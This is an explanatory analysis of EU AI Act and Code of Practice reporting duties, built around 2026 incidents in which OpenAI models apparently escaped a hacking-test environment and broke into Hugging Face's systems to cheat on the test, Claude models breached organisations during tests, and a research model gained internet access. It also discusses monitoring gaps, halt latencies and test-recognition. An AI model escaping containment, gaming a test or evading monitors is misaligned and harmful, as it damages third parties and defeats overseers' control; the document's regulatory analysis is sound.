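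Suppose a company learns on 7 December that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network. It would have to report the breach by 12 December. If the hospital counted as critical infrastructure and the attack had irreversibly disrupted its operation, the deadline would be 9 December.

The Code covers more incidents than the Act explicitly does. The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) includes deaths, disrupted infrastructure and serious harm to property, but it does not mention cybersecurity breaches and refers to AI systems rather than models. Signatories have promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Meta, which has not signed, could argue that it does not have to report a breach that causes none of the listed harms.

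In the United States, California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) adds that the Illinois law explicitly covers development, although its main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model.

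### July 2026: the Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to the police, but did not know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, already a commercial product, and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Astra was not involved.

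OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the models stole no customer data.

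OpenAI had given Sol a High rating for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework required security controls during the development of such a model and safeguards against misalignment before its large-scale internal use. OpenAI later said that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack, which suggests that it already had the necessary protections. The framework leaves OpenAI to judge which safeguards are sufficient, so this does not prove that the company broke it.

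Commentators disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it did not, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The trade association DIGITAL SME argues that OpenAI had legal duties for Sol because Sol was already available in Europe.

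The exemption is a better argument for the research model than for Sol, because customers were already using Sol, which makes it hard to describe the test as coming before release. OpenAI could still argue that it was testing a special version of Sol with fewer safeguards, or that the research model did most of the damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework weakens that defence, because OpenAI applies it to some internal models where the risk comes from getting around oversight, as happened here. No authority has ruled on any of these arguments.

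OpenAI filed a serious incident report, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). Filing was sensible if the law was uncertain, and it was not an admission that the Act applied. If the Code applied, the deadline was probably the five days allowed for reporting a cybersecurity breach.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Gao reports that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. On 31 July, however, Commission officials told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public (Foo, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

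Benifei and the officials could both be right if the Commission knew in advance and the Parliament did not. The attack became public on 16 July and OpenAI's role in it on 21 July, so the officials' "before" could refer to either date. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met a five-day deadline without knowing when it first learned that its models were involved.

In July, OpenAI already had duties under Article 55, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. No authority has said whether the Commission can now fine a company for something it failed to do before 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if the failure continued after that date, for example if the company kept relying on a risk assessment it knew to be inadequate.

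### 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It told Axios that it would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, "as required" by the framework (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused the work that did not meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act by itself.

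"Critical" has no meaning in the Act, so the announcement did not itself create a legal duty. If training Astra took more than 10^25 operations, OpenAI should already have notified the Commission. As a signatory of the Code, it also had to protect an unreleased model's weights and could continue development only if it judged the risks acceptable. OpenAI could dispute whether the Act applied to Astra at this stage, but it intended to sell the model, so it would regardless have had to complete the Code's full risk assessment before release.

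OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing Astra. Its announcement does not name the AI Office or mention a notification to the Commission, but OpenAI may still have sent one, since it does not have to make notifications public.

### August and September: the pauses and the first release

OpenAI's first pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, not to Astra's rating. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

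The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards but sets no length for such pauses, and OpenAI decides when the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI limited access and added safeguards before it resumed, much as Measure 4.2 of the Code requires when a risk is unacceptable. The public record does not show whether OpenAI treated these as steps under the Code or made the decision about the remaining risk that the Code requires.

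Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested whether it would behave as the models had in July. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and put tempting targets in the surrounding systems. With its commercial safeguards turned off, Sol tried to attack those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a closely related problem. The result is weaker evidence about situations OpenAI did not think to simulate. A model that recognised the test might also have behaved better than usual.

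On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later. The Code required a completed risk assessment and at least an interim Model Report by then, but these are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI delivered them.

OpenAI stopped work again on 20 September, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In August, the company had said that it designed its new network controls so that one compromised component could not open a path to the internet. Either more than one control failed in September, or the research model was running somewhere that those controls did not yet fully protect.

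A separate case from September shows how uncertain the reporting duty is. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on a recently discovered incident known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but said the company had not filed a formal incident report. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Not filing one would be a breach only if this incident was serious enough, and the Commission has not announced whether it was.

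### November: a new release and new safety cases

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, again with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. On 18 November, it published new rules for its own work. OpenAI now uses safety cases, as Google does, and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Its most advanced training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

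Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework already required the Safety Advisory Group to review reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. The main addition is the earlier review, before staff start using the model. It is least clear whether the Act applies at that stage, so OpenAI's voluntary rule may apply where the law does not. But OpenAI can change the rule, and no regulator has to approve the safety cases.

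The 35-second limit covers only the last step, after someone orders a halt. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and gave staff another 30 minutes to check whether a serious alert was false. If those times still apply, a model could act for about an hour before anyone orders a halt. An agent that carried out 20,000 actions evenly over a 48-hour weekend would complete more than 400 in that hour.

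The Code required a new risk assessment and Model Report for the November model unless an exemption applied. Public sources don't show whether the AI Office had received the full report or accepted its reasoning.

### From information requests to possible investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information" and all went to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

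The questions concerned security, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. The AI Office wrote to many companies at once, so receiving a request did not mean a company was under suspicion.

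The Commission sharpened its tone in September. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Insufficient information is one of the grounds on which the Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92.

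By late November, the Commission had asked for more details about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called on the EU in an open letter to follow up the information requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. The organisations also want the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results. This would address a weakness of information requests, which yield only what a company knows and chooses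 to describe, even though a misleading answer risks a fine.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations into both companies in December or January, citing people familiar with the matter (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies to its requests. As of 6 December, it had not announced proceedings, a finding of breach or a fine against either company.

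Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research activities. Legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covers internal research. The Commission might avoid part of this dispute by asking whether providers of models already on sale, such as Sol, had properly assessed the risk that a model would escape from a test. It would have to address the exemption if it wanted to hold OpenAI responsible for the research model as well.
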